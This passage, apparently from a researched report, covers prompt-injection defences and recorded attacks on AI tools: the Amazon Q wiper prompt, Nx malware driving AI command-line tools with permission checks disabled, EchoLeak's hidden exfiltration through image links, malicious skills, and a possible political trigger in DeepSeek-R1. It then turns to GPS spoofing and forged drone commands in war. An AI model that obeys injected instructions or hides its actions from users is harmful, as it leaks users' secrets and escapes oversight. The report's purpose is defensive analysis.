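A separate detector can screen what the agent reads. In AgentDojo, one detector cut the attack success rate to 8%, but its false alarms stopped a good deal of legitimate work. A scanner caught 90.7% of the malicious skills that Qu and colleagues had written. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model. Only 1.6% of the skills got past all three models tested on Claude Code, so a company could require several different models to approve a skill before installing it, though it would have to run each of them.

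More ambitious designs keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do. CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or an account number. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a modest loss for office work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a Microsoft design called FIDES and a technique called "spotlighting" for isolating untrusted inputs.

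Such a design would stop an email from making the headquarters assistant forward a file that nobody asked it to send. It would protect the patrol drone less, because a false label or position would misdirect the drone without changing its plan.

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the model accepts malicious instructions, provided the limits cover the actions the attack uses. When Zhang and colleagues let agents run only a short list of harmless commands, the worm's tasks never ran. But agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because writing to a file and sending a message didn't count as running a command. A worm whose task needed no commands would still have worked.

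The worm's success rate fell to zero at every stage when the agent's tools ran in a sandbox, because its text never reached the real settings file. A sandbox is an isolated environment that the computer deletes after each session. This isolation doesn't depend on the model, so the result would hold for any model as long as the sandbox had no flaw. However, the agent's useful changes are also lost unless the owner sets up a controlled way to save them.

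Few owners seem to run their agents in a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found none in 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published online, although 51 required a login. Published files may not be typical of private ones, but the pattern would fit owners who worry about strangers using their agent and not about what it reads. A login doesn't help when an authorised user asks the agent to open a message that contains malicious instructions.

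Human approval depends on patience. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another user permanently approved one harmless command, but this also approved the program that runs all commands, which switched off the protection. The approval request also has to show the action itself, because the contest's winning attacks left no sign in the agent's reply. An officer who asked for a summary and sees "forward this file to an outside address" has a good chance of spotting the problem, but an operator who sees a distant truck labelled "hostile" may have nothing to check the label against.

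## Recorded attacks on AI software in use

Real attackers must first gain access, unlike researchers who test prompt injection, who can put text in an agent's input themselves. In the best-documented attacks, the attackers gained access mostly with stolen credentials, then used an AI tool, or the software around it, against the people who had installed it.

### The deletion order in Amazon's coding assistant

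Amazon Q is an AI assistant that can write code and run commands through an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular code editor. Amazon keeps the extension's code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software projects, where anyone can propose a change to it. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone proposed a change on 13 July 2025 and later claimed to have been given administrator credentials in response.

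Amazon's cloud company, AWS, explains the cause in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Its automated build system held an access token, a kind of password for software, with more permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the project, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

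The code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS found that the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. Security researchers had alerted the company, which revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the intruder claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and to have made the instruction defective on purpose. Whether or not this is true, none of Amazon's safeguards stopped the attack. Because the code never ran, the case does not show whether the assistant would have obeyed the instruction. Reports that the attack exposed nearly a million users are based on the extension's 964,000 installations since its launch, not on the number of people who installed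 the bad version.

### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

The attack on Nx a month later did cause harm. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installations a week. According to a timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, its developers introduced a flaw into an automated workflow on 21 August 2025, and a security researcher pointed it out publicly that evening. The team tried to withdraw the workflow the next day, but it remained in older branches of the project, and on 24 August an attacker used it to steal the token for publishing Nx packages.

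Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, describes what followed:

1. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm, a public registry of software packages.
2. When a developer installed one, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for passwords, tokens and other sensitive data.
3. The script also tried to use any AI command-line tools it found, such as Claude or Gemini, to look for more.
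4. It uploaded the results to a new public repository (a project folder) in the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could read them.

The script started the AI tools with their permission checks switched off and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets. It also changed victims' settings so that their computers shut down whenever they opened a new terminal window, according to *s1ngularity* (2025) by Wiz, a cloud security company.

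Members of the Nx community reported the malicious packages. The packages lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's normal release process attaches, so the team knew that someone had bypassed that process. The registry still let people install the packages, which were available for four hours.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that still worked. Someone then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the leaked files down.

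The victims' AI tools contributed little to this. Wiz estimated that about half of victims had one installed, and GitGuardian estimated a third. GitGuardian found that the script had targeted an AI tool on 366 machines, of which 95 (26%) produced the list of files. That is a rare measurement of success in a real attack, but it doesn't show how often the tools obeyed, because some failed for other reasons. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, and that Gemini's default limit on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Other tools had run out of credit, or searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

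The attacker rewrote the request during the attack. One version described the search as an authorised security test, which led to more refusals. The AI searches leaked more than 20,000 files containing fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, under 5% of all those found. Ordinary code, written to check the places where programmers keep their credentials, found the rest.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

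Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak them. The attack, called EchoLeak, needed no malicious code on the victim's computer and no stolen password. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The email's instructions were worded like a note to its human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and a trusted Microsoft service relayed the request containing those details to the attacker's server.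 Copilot was also instructed not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a flaw that researchers demonstrated, not a recorded attack, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their paper's title. It is still stronger evidence than an experiment on a test application, because it got past the defences of a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Attacks could also have gone undetected, since few people would report a missing picture.

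### Miasma and the settings files

Miasma is a worm that steals programmers' credentials and uses them to spread to more projects. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that the worm reached Microsoft twice in 2026. On 19 May attackers used a stolen publishing token to release three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package. On 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to add five files to the durabletask repository on GitHub.

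One of the files was a program that stole credentials. The other four made programmers' own tools run it:

| Tool | How the planted file worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | A setting ran the program when a session started |
| Gemini CLI | A setting ran the program when a session started |
| VS Code | A setting ran the program when someone opened the project |
| Cursor | A written instruction told the AI agent that running the program was a necessary part of setup |

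Only the attack on Cursor depended on a model's decision. In the other three tools, the surrounding software ran the program automatically, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. The attacker also backdated the change to March 2020 and described it as an edit to the source code, though it left that code unchanged.

Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi attributes the shutdown to automatic abuse detection. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) describes all 73 as compromised, but Kurmi documents the planted files in only one. One of the disabled repositories held a tool that programmers around the world used to install software on Microsoft's cloud, and their deployments stopped working.

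Microsoft later restored all 73 repositories and notified a small number of customers, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*. The outage is the best-documented harm. The extent of the breach and the number of people who lost credentials are unclear, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*.

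It is also unclear how the attacker got back in. TechRadar attributes this to a failure to change the credentials after the May attack. Kurmi considers that possible, but says the worm may instead have stolen the contributor's new credentials, or the attacker may have used somebody else's token and put the contributor's name on the change.

The signature check that exposed the Nx packages does not help if the attacker has the real key. The security firm FalconFeeds made this point about Shai-Hulud, a related worm, in comments that The Hacker News (2026) published. If a malicious release carries the usual publisher's valid signature, the registry treats it like any routine update.

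### Malicious skills in public registries

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 agent skills from two public registries in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns. They ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in an isolated environment baited with fake credentials. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157.

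One actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands. The most common kind, with 110 skills, downloaded and ran outside code, usually to steal data. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions or safety rules without running outside code, and eight did both.

Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful elements in the skills' written instruction files rather than their program files. The attacks were less novel than this figure suggests, because a written instruction can tell the agent to download and run a program. Only a third of the harmful elements worked by manipulating the agent or hiding instructions from the user.

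The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed. About 2% of that sample were attacks that needed several sessions to work, which suggests that the survey missed around 80 of this kind. Another 93% contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the test. An inactive trigger doesn't prove bad intent, but the true number could be far above 157. The survey counted packages, so it doesn't show how many users the skills harmed.

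Later counts of malicious skills vary widely. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among 150,108 skills from seven registries, or 0.27%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a finding by the technology company Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 in ClawHub, about 20% of that registry. A single campaign can make up much of a small registry, so no one percentage describes the risk of installing a skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of them familiar software attacks delivered as skills. It found that 86.3% used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that first required the user or agent to install something else.

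### Which attacks used learned behaviour

None of these attacks is known to have used behaviour that a model learned from poisoned data.

| Case | Malicious code | Instructions to an AI tool | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Yes, but it failed to run | Yes, inside that code | None to customers, according to AWS |
| Nx | Yes, and it found most of the secrets | Yes, with limited success | Over 2,000 secrets leaked and thousands of private repositories exposed |
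| EchoLeak | No | Yes | None known |
| Miasma at Microsoft | Yes | Yes, for one tool of four | An outage, with an unknown number of stolen credentials |
| 157 public skills | In most | In some | Not measured |

Matsuoka calls the AI tools in the Nx attack "confused deputies", meaning sound tools that an intruder on the same machine commanded. The most destructive program in Matsuoka's review, a November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud, worked without AI. It got into 796 packages and carried code to destroy the files in a user's home folder if it could neither steal data nor spread. The review doesn't show how often that code ran.

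Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, and so no confirmed hostile use of one. The evidence reviewed ends on 5 August 2026, four months ago. People have uploaded malicious model files to public sites, but the known ones rely on ordinary code that runs when someone loads the file, not on anything the model learned.

One likely reason is that an attacker with a stolen publishing token can reach thousands of machines within hours, while someone who poisons web text has to wait for a developer to train a model on it and may end up with a backdoor that rarely works. This reason applies less to a state that wants long-term access to a well-guarded system. Another reason is that a learned backdoor is hard to confirm. An investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it causes the behaviour, and show that someone planted it.

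### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of proving intent

A test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, shows how hard it is to prove intent. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and ran every combination five times. Another model judged the answers. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

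Without such a description, 19% of the answers had severe security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also led to significantly less secure code. In a larger task, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group that let anyone open the administrator's page. Its website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

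This resembles a backdoor with a political trigger. If an attacker had planted it, the victims would be R1's own users. But several innocent explanations fit the evidence.

Chance may account for part of the headline figure. Each description produced 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the gap of 8.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7.4 points. Among 120 comparisons, about six would pass the usual test of significance by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for that. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the subjects with weaker code are closely related.

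CrowdStrike suggests the effect is a by-product of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat some subjects as bad. The model could then have learned to respond badly in general to those subjects, including by writing careless code. Researchers have seen similar effects, known as emergent misalignment, in other models. R1's refusals fit this account, since it declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

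Some coverage went further. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules, which implies a purpose that the test didn't establish.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate. A saboteur would probably want a more reliable result than eight extra flawed answers in a hundred, and would want flaws that were easy to exploit, but some of R1's bad code didn't run. However, a weak effect would also be easier to pass off as an accident, and the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted through web text often failed. Someone with only the weights can measure the behaviour but can't determine the reason for it. Stronger evidence would have to come from DeepSeek's training data, its internal records, or versions of the model from before and after the political training.

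### What incident records miss

Records of attacks include only the ones somebody noticed. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority hadn't known about it, even though their secrets had been on public web pages. An attack that sent the data to a private server would have been harder to find. A learned backdoor would be harder still, because it leaves no suspicious file or stolen token, and a harmful action could pass for an ordinary mistake by the model.

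Companies also decide how much to disclose. According to SC Media, AWS at first described the Amazon Q attack as an attempted code change and only later said it had shipped the malicious code to users. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised the delay, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public traces of the attacker's activity. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, a security researcher who found a different flaw in the same assistant says Amazon fixed it without publishing an advisory. Kurmi notes that when developers asked why Microsoft's deployment tool had vanished from GitHub, the company first cited a violation of GitHub's policies and, twelve minutes later, an "internal management issue".

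Public databases can add errors. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards", while AWS attributes it to a syntax error. A reader who relied on the database would think a defence had worked. Attack totals can also be too high if they include researchers' demonstrations or the 2026 intrusions by AI models during security tests, which no adversary directed.

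Military cases are probably the largest gap in this record. All the incidents here involve office software or programmers' tools, where outside researchers can inspect public code and security companies gain customers by publishing what they find. Nobody outside an army can scan the models on its closed networks. An army that discovered a poisoned targeting system would have good reason to keep it secret, since announcing it would reveal a weakness and show the enemy that the method had worked. The attacker would also stay silent, to use the method again. The lack of public military cases is therefore very weak evidence that none has happened.

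## Forged orders and hijacked drones in war

An army would have reason to hide a poisoned model, but public records of false orders and false navigation signals go back to the Second World War. In these cases the enemy mostly deceived a person or an ordinary radio receiver, and machine learning played little or no part.

### Operation Corona

In 1943, German night-fighter pilots relied on ground controllers, who used radar to track British bombers and told the pilots by radio where to fly. In Operation Corona, the Royal Air Force recruited fluent German speakers, many of them Jews who had fled Nazi Germany, to pose as German air-defence officers. Broadcasting from large transmitters in Kent, they cancelled genuine orders, sent fighters to the wrong place or told pilots to land.

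Corona harmed Germany through the bombers that its night fighters failed to find. That harm is hard to measure, because night fighters often missed bombers even without British interference. The operation involved no AI, and the pilots did not fire on their own side.

Scharre thought soldiers might see through an order to attack their own side, but Corona's orders were harder to dismiss because they were ordinary. A pilot had little reason to doubt a native speaker who told him to land. The patrol drone's planner might likewise reject an order to bomb its own base but accept one to patrol a different road, leaving a convoy unprotected.

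### The RQ-170 and the Texas test

Iranian forces captured a US surveillance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, near the city of Kashmar on 5 December 2011. Iran announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it safely, although early Western news reports claimed that Iran had shot it down. The US government at first denied Iran's claims. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back, but this did not establish why it came down. US officials suggested a malfunction.

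In the best-known version of Iran's claim, false satellite signals led the autopilot to land the drone in the wrong country. A safe landing would fit that account, but a drone that loses contact and glides down might also survive. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which an outsider can't generate, so spoofing would have worked only if the drone was using open civilian signals or Iran recorded genuine signals and rebroadcast them. The cause remains in dispute without the flight records, but neither account involves a learned model.

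Iran's claim helped motivate an experiment at the University of Texas, according to *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012). The US Department of Homeland Security agreed to a trial if the researchers, led by Todd Humphreys, supplied all the equipment, including the drone they would attack. They chose the Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone that police forces used, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

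On 19 June 2012, a drone hovered at about 60 feet (18 metres) over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico while researchers on a hilltop a kilometre away sent it false signals, according to a WIRED report reproduced by the UT Radionavigation Lab. They used a device that cost about $1,000 and software that had taken four years to develop. The signals made the drone register a climb that wasn't happening.

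A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distance to at least four satellites, and it gets each distance from the time a signal takes to arrive:

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time).

Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a false signal with a timing error that small can add 300 metres to a distance. The Hornet Mini combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic sensor and motion sensors, using a standard method called an extended Kalman filter. In its simplest form, the filter computes

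new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the measurement gets. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 18 metres, the false GPS signal gives 20, and K is 0.5. The new estimate is 19 metres, so the autopilot descends by a metre to correct an error that doesn't exist. Repeating this brings the drone down. Many filters discard readings that are far from the prediction, so an attacker does better with small steps.

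The filter follows equations that engineers wrote, so the test was not an attack on AI. The test is good evidence that spoofing can steer a drone that carries several sensors besides GPS, which WNCG describes as representative of those on much larger commercial drones. But the drone used civilian GPS and belonged to the attackers, so the test can't show what happened to the RQ-170.

A month later, Humphreys described the hijacking to a congressional subcommittee (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). The Alcalde's *UT Professor Warns Congress About Drone Hacking* (2012) reports his view that civilian drones would stay vulnerable without encrypted systems, which would be expensive to require.

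### Russian drones that flew into Belarus

Ukraine has used spoofing on a much larger scale. In an essay quoted by the Kyiv Post, Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top general, wrote of a nationwide system called Pokrova that could replace genuine satellite signals with false ones. Its main targets are Shahed drones, Iranian-designed explosive aircraft that fly to coordinates set before launch.

Ukraine's air force reports how many drones it shot down and how many were "lost", meaning they neither fell to air defences nor reached their targets. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) gives the air force's figures for two of the three attacks below. For 26 November, the fourth column shows the number of drones that the air force credited to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's equipment.

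| Attack in 2024 | Launched | Shot down | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 26 November | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 1–2 December | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |

Some of these drones would have failed anyway, but the usual failure rate of 4% cited by the Kyiv Post would account for only four or five of the 110 launched in December. Decoys are a bigger problem for the figures, because Russia mixes cheap ones with armed drones, and a decoy that runs out of fuel in a field may well count as lost. The rise since October could therefore reflect more decoys as well as better spoofing. The air force is also reporting on its own success.

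The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, told Vakulina that the number of drones entering Belarus rose from nine in July 2024 to 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Belarus is Russia's ally, so this counts as diversion towards the drones' own side. But Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones in November, so only about 6% ended up there. If 40% were lost, or about 1,000 drones, most must have come down elsewhere.

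The true number in Belarus may be higher. The authorities detained a homeowner in the town of Kalinkavichy after a camera mounted on the house filmed a drone crashing. Belarus also scrambled jets against the drones, which led the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to suggest that Moscow had not warned its ally.

John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, told Vakulina that Ukraine gradually steers the drones off course. This may explain why they reach Belarus instead of turning straight back to Russia. To pull a drone 100 kilometres sideways over two hours, false signals must add an apparent drift of roughly 14 metres per second, the same as a side wind of 50 kilometres an hour would cause. The method can work because the autopilot has to correct for real wind, so it can't simply ignore such readings.

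The evidence that some drones flew back to Russia is weaker. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology* cites the French newspaper Le Monde, which quoted a source close to Ukrainian military intelligence. No independent group has published counts for Russia like those for Belarus. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) claims that spoofing also causes some drones to land.

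Much spoofing is cruder than these claims suggest. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), says in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* that spoofing often just transmits wrong timing information, which confuses the drones. A confused drone may cross a border even though nobody sent it there. None of this depends on AI, because a Shahed that follows satellite coordinates doesn't need a learned model.

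### Drones in the Baltic states and other cases from 2026

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones flew from Russian airspace into Latvia and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them from targets in Russia. Höller (2026) calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic, in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. In March another stray Ukrainian drone had hit a power plant's chimney in the Baltic states.

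If Sybiha is right, this is the clearest recent case of an enemy turning weapons on their owner's friends. His statement is strong evidence that the drones were Ukrainian, since admitting it embarrassed his government, but weaker evidence that Russia diverted them deliberately, since that claim shifts the blame to Russia. Ordinary jamming, which only drowns out genuine signals, could also have made the drones drift off course.

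RNT Foundation's *Russia attacks NATO with drones* (2026) responds to a similar report in the Telegraph. It notes that if the report is true, Ukraine still flies some drones that depend on GPS. The foundation thinks that if the report is false, Russia might be covering up attacks it made with its own equipment. Sybiha's admission makes a cover-up unlikely in the case of the depot.

Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia on the night before 11 November. Nobody was hurt. Monitoring channels also counted at least 12 Russian Banderol missiles entering Belarus in August, one of which reportedly flew 120 kilometres into the country before it ran out of fuel. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Banderol Missile Ends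 Up in Belarus After Veering Away* says that the role of electronic warfare is unclear and that nobody has independently verified the flight.

Forging commands is a different technique from sending false navigation signals. An officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, call sign Secret, told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that his soldiers pose as the operators of Russian drones and send them commands. For a time, they told drones to reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real operator, failed to find a new one and fell to the ground.

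The unit also exploits drones that turn back when they lose their signal. The soldiers jam the drone until it retreats, stop until it advances, then jam it again, and it can circle until it runs out of fuel. Scharre would call this behavioral hacking. The officer is describing his own unit's successes and gives no success rate, but he showed the reporters maps of Russian drones starting to avoid his position. Both tricks exploit fixed rules and don't require the drone to have AI.

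### Malware in drones meant for capture

Soldiers on both sides reuse captured drones, which gives an enemy a way to deliver tampered equipment. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* describes a claim, made in a video, that code in Ukrainian drones could damage a computer's USB port, block reprogramming, or let Ukraine hijack a drone that Russians had put back into service. In some cases it could reveal the new operator's location.

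Only the hijacking and the exposed location would turn the drone against its new users. Damaging a port just denies them the equipment.

The evidence is thin, and the reports aren't independent of one another. The video appears to come from Russian sources, and UAS Vision's *Ukraine’s Trojan Horse Drones Expose Russian Operators After Capture* leads back to a Reddit post that featured it. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* also relies on Russian complaints. Russian soldiers had no obvious reason to invent a danger to themselves, but Ukraine benefits from the story even if it is false, because it discourages Russians from reusing captured drones. No public case shows a hijacked drone attacking its new owners.

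The reports describe ordinary malicious code. A learned backdoor could spread the same way if an army copied the target-recognition model from a captured drone, and wiping the drone's other software would not remove the backdoor.

### Authenticating an order

Suppose headquarters sends the patrol drone this order: "Drone 12, order 418, attack the vehicle at grid reference G, valid until 14:30." The radio message carries an extra number that lets the drone check where the order came from. There are two common ways to make that number.

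With a shared key, headquarters and the drone hold the same secret number k. Headquarters computes a tag,

tag = MAC(k, order),

where MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can feasibly predict without k. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the tags differ. An enemy who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of being right. This is fast and suits a small computer, but an enemy who captures the drone and extracts k can forge orders to every other drone that uses the same key.

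With a digital signature, the drone holds only the public key, so a captured drone contains nothing that helps the enemy sign orders.

Neither method is enough if the enemy records order 418 and sends it again the next day, when a friendly truck is parked at G, because the tag or signature would still be valid. The drone has to store the highest order number it has accepted and reject any order whose number isn't higher. The expiry time helps too, but only if the drone's clock is right. Vakulina reports a warning from Ukraine's General Staff that electronic warfare can disrupt the clocks in civilians' phones. A drone that sets its clock by satellite could have the same problem, and a false signal might make an expired order look current.

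Here is how the check deals with different attacks on the same order:

| What the enemy does | Result |
|---|---|
| Invents an order without the key | The drone rejects it |
| Changes G to the position of a friendly truck | The drone rejects it, because the tag no longer fits |
| Repeats order 418 the next day | The drone rejects it, if it keeps count |
| Jams the radio | No order arrives |
| Steals a working command terminal | The drone accepts forged orders |
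| Recruits an officer who can issue orders | The drone accepts the officer's orders |
| Tricks headquarters into marking a friendly truck as hostile | The drone accepts a genuine order to attack it |
| Sends false satellite signals | The drone accepts the order but may attack the wrong place |

If the Russian drones had required a valid tag on every command, the reconnect trick should have failed. Jamming them until they turned back would still have worked, because jamming sends no command for the drones to check.

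Headquarters can cancel a stolen key, but it must first notice the theft and then reach drones that may be out of contact. Changing keys every day limits the damage to a day. An army can guard against a disloyal officer by requiring two people to sign any order to fire. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, has accused a serviceman of preparing coordinates for a Russian missile strike on naval drones. He allegedly leaked information rather than issuing orders, but the case shows that Russia recruits people with inside access.

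Requiring a second officer to sign an order does little against false data, because both officers would be looking at the same map. They would need a source that the enemy hasn't tampered with, such as a call to the convoy. An enemy may also study its target first to make the false data plausible. Michigan Public (2023) quotes a Ukrainian official on malware that collected Starlink satellite terminal settings, which Russia could use to locate particular units.

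Authenticating navigation signals is harder than authenticating orders. A satellite could sign its messages, but a receiver uses each message's arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite. An enemy could record a genuine signed signal and rebroadcast it slightly late, and the signature would still be valid even though the calculated distance would be wrong. The receiver needs other checks, such as comparing its calculated position with data from its motion sensors or a camera.

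### The Patriot shootdowns as a baseline

Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 without any enemy interference, killing three men. On 23 March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radars, and on 2 April another misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The batteries were highly automated, but they followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning.

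If an enemy had caused the loss of the Tornado, perhaps by interfering with its friend-or-foe signal, investigators would have found much the same faults in the software, the signal and the operator's judgement. Because those faults were real and enough to explain the loss, investigators would have had little reason to look for sabotage.

Repeated errors could reveal sabotage. Suppose the army's classifier mislabels 0.03% of friendly trucks, the highest rate the earlier test on 10,000 pictures allowed, and its fleet passes 1,000 friendly trucks a day. That gives about 0.3 errors a day, or 0.0125 an hour. If errors were independent, the chance of three or more in an hour would be about 0.0125³ ÷ 6, or one in three million, so three mislabelled trucks in an hour would suggest a common cause. But that cause could be innocent, such as a new type of camouflage net. The two Patriot losses, for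 example, came ten days apart. A saboteur who strikes only once would also leave no such pattern.

To tell whether an error came from poisoning or an ordinary flaw, an army would have to keep the raw camera images and an exact copy of the model's weights. Investigators could then cover parts of an image one at a time and see which part changes the label from "hostile" to "friendly". This might reveal the mark that caused the error, but it would not show whether someone deliberately trained the classifier to react to it, because models trained on clean data also pick up odd associations.

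A navigation fault can also be mistaken for enemy interference. A government whose drone hits a friendly country has an incentive to blame the enemy, and only the flight data would show which caused the strike.

### Whether more autonomy helps

A drone that navigates on its own relies on fewer signals that an enemy could forge. Russia has made its attack drones more autonomous in this way, and their results over Kyiv are the best available evidence on the tradeoffs. That evidence comes mainly from one man, Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. Ukrinform's *ウクライナ大統領顧問、ロシア軍の自爆型無人機が電子戦空間を回避してキーウに到達する詳細を説明* (2026) presents his account in three stages.

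1. Russian drones found their targets by satellite, and Ukraine built defences around Kyiv that disrupted the signals.
2. Russia began steering drones by radio. After what Beskrestnov called a month of hell, with hits on bridges, warehouses and petrol stations, Ukraine hurriedly built a second system to block the radio link.
3. Russia introduced optical navigation, which electronic warfare doesn't affect.

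The second system worked for a while. In early November, УНН's *Киев защитили специальным «куполом» от реактивных «шахедов»* (2026) reported that the radio-controlled attacks had paused while Russia looked for other methods. Russia has also tried to protect the radio link. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range drones joined in mesh networks, where each aircraft can relay signals for others. For the third stage, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the drones compare the ground with stored pictures of it.

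Beskrestnov says that a jammed Shahed loses its position and circles over the city looking for a signal rather than crashing, and that this circling helps air-defence crews. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports his statement that electronic warfare can't shoot down or redirect the drones now attacking Kyiv. The drones diverted into Belarus in 2024 relied more on satellites, so his statement doesn't contradict those diversions, but it suggests that the method is much less effective against newer drones.

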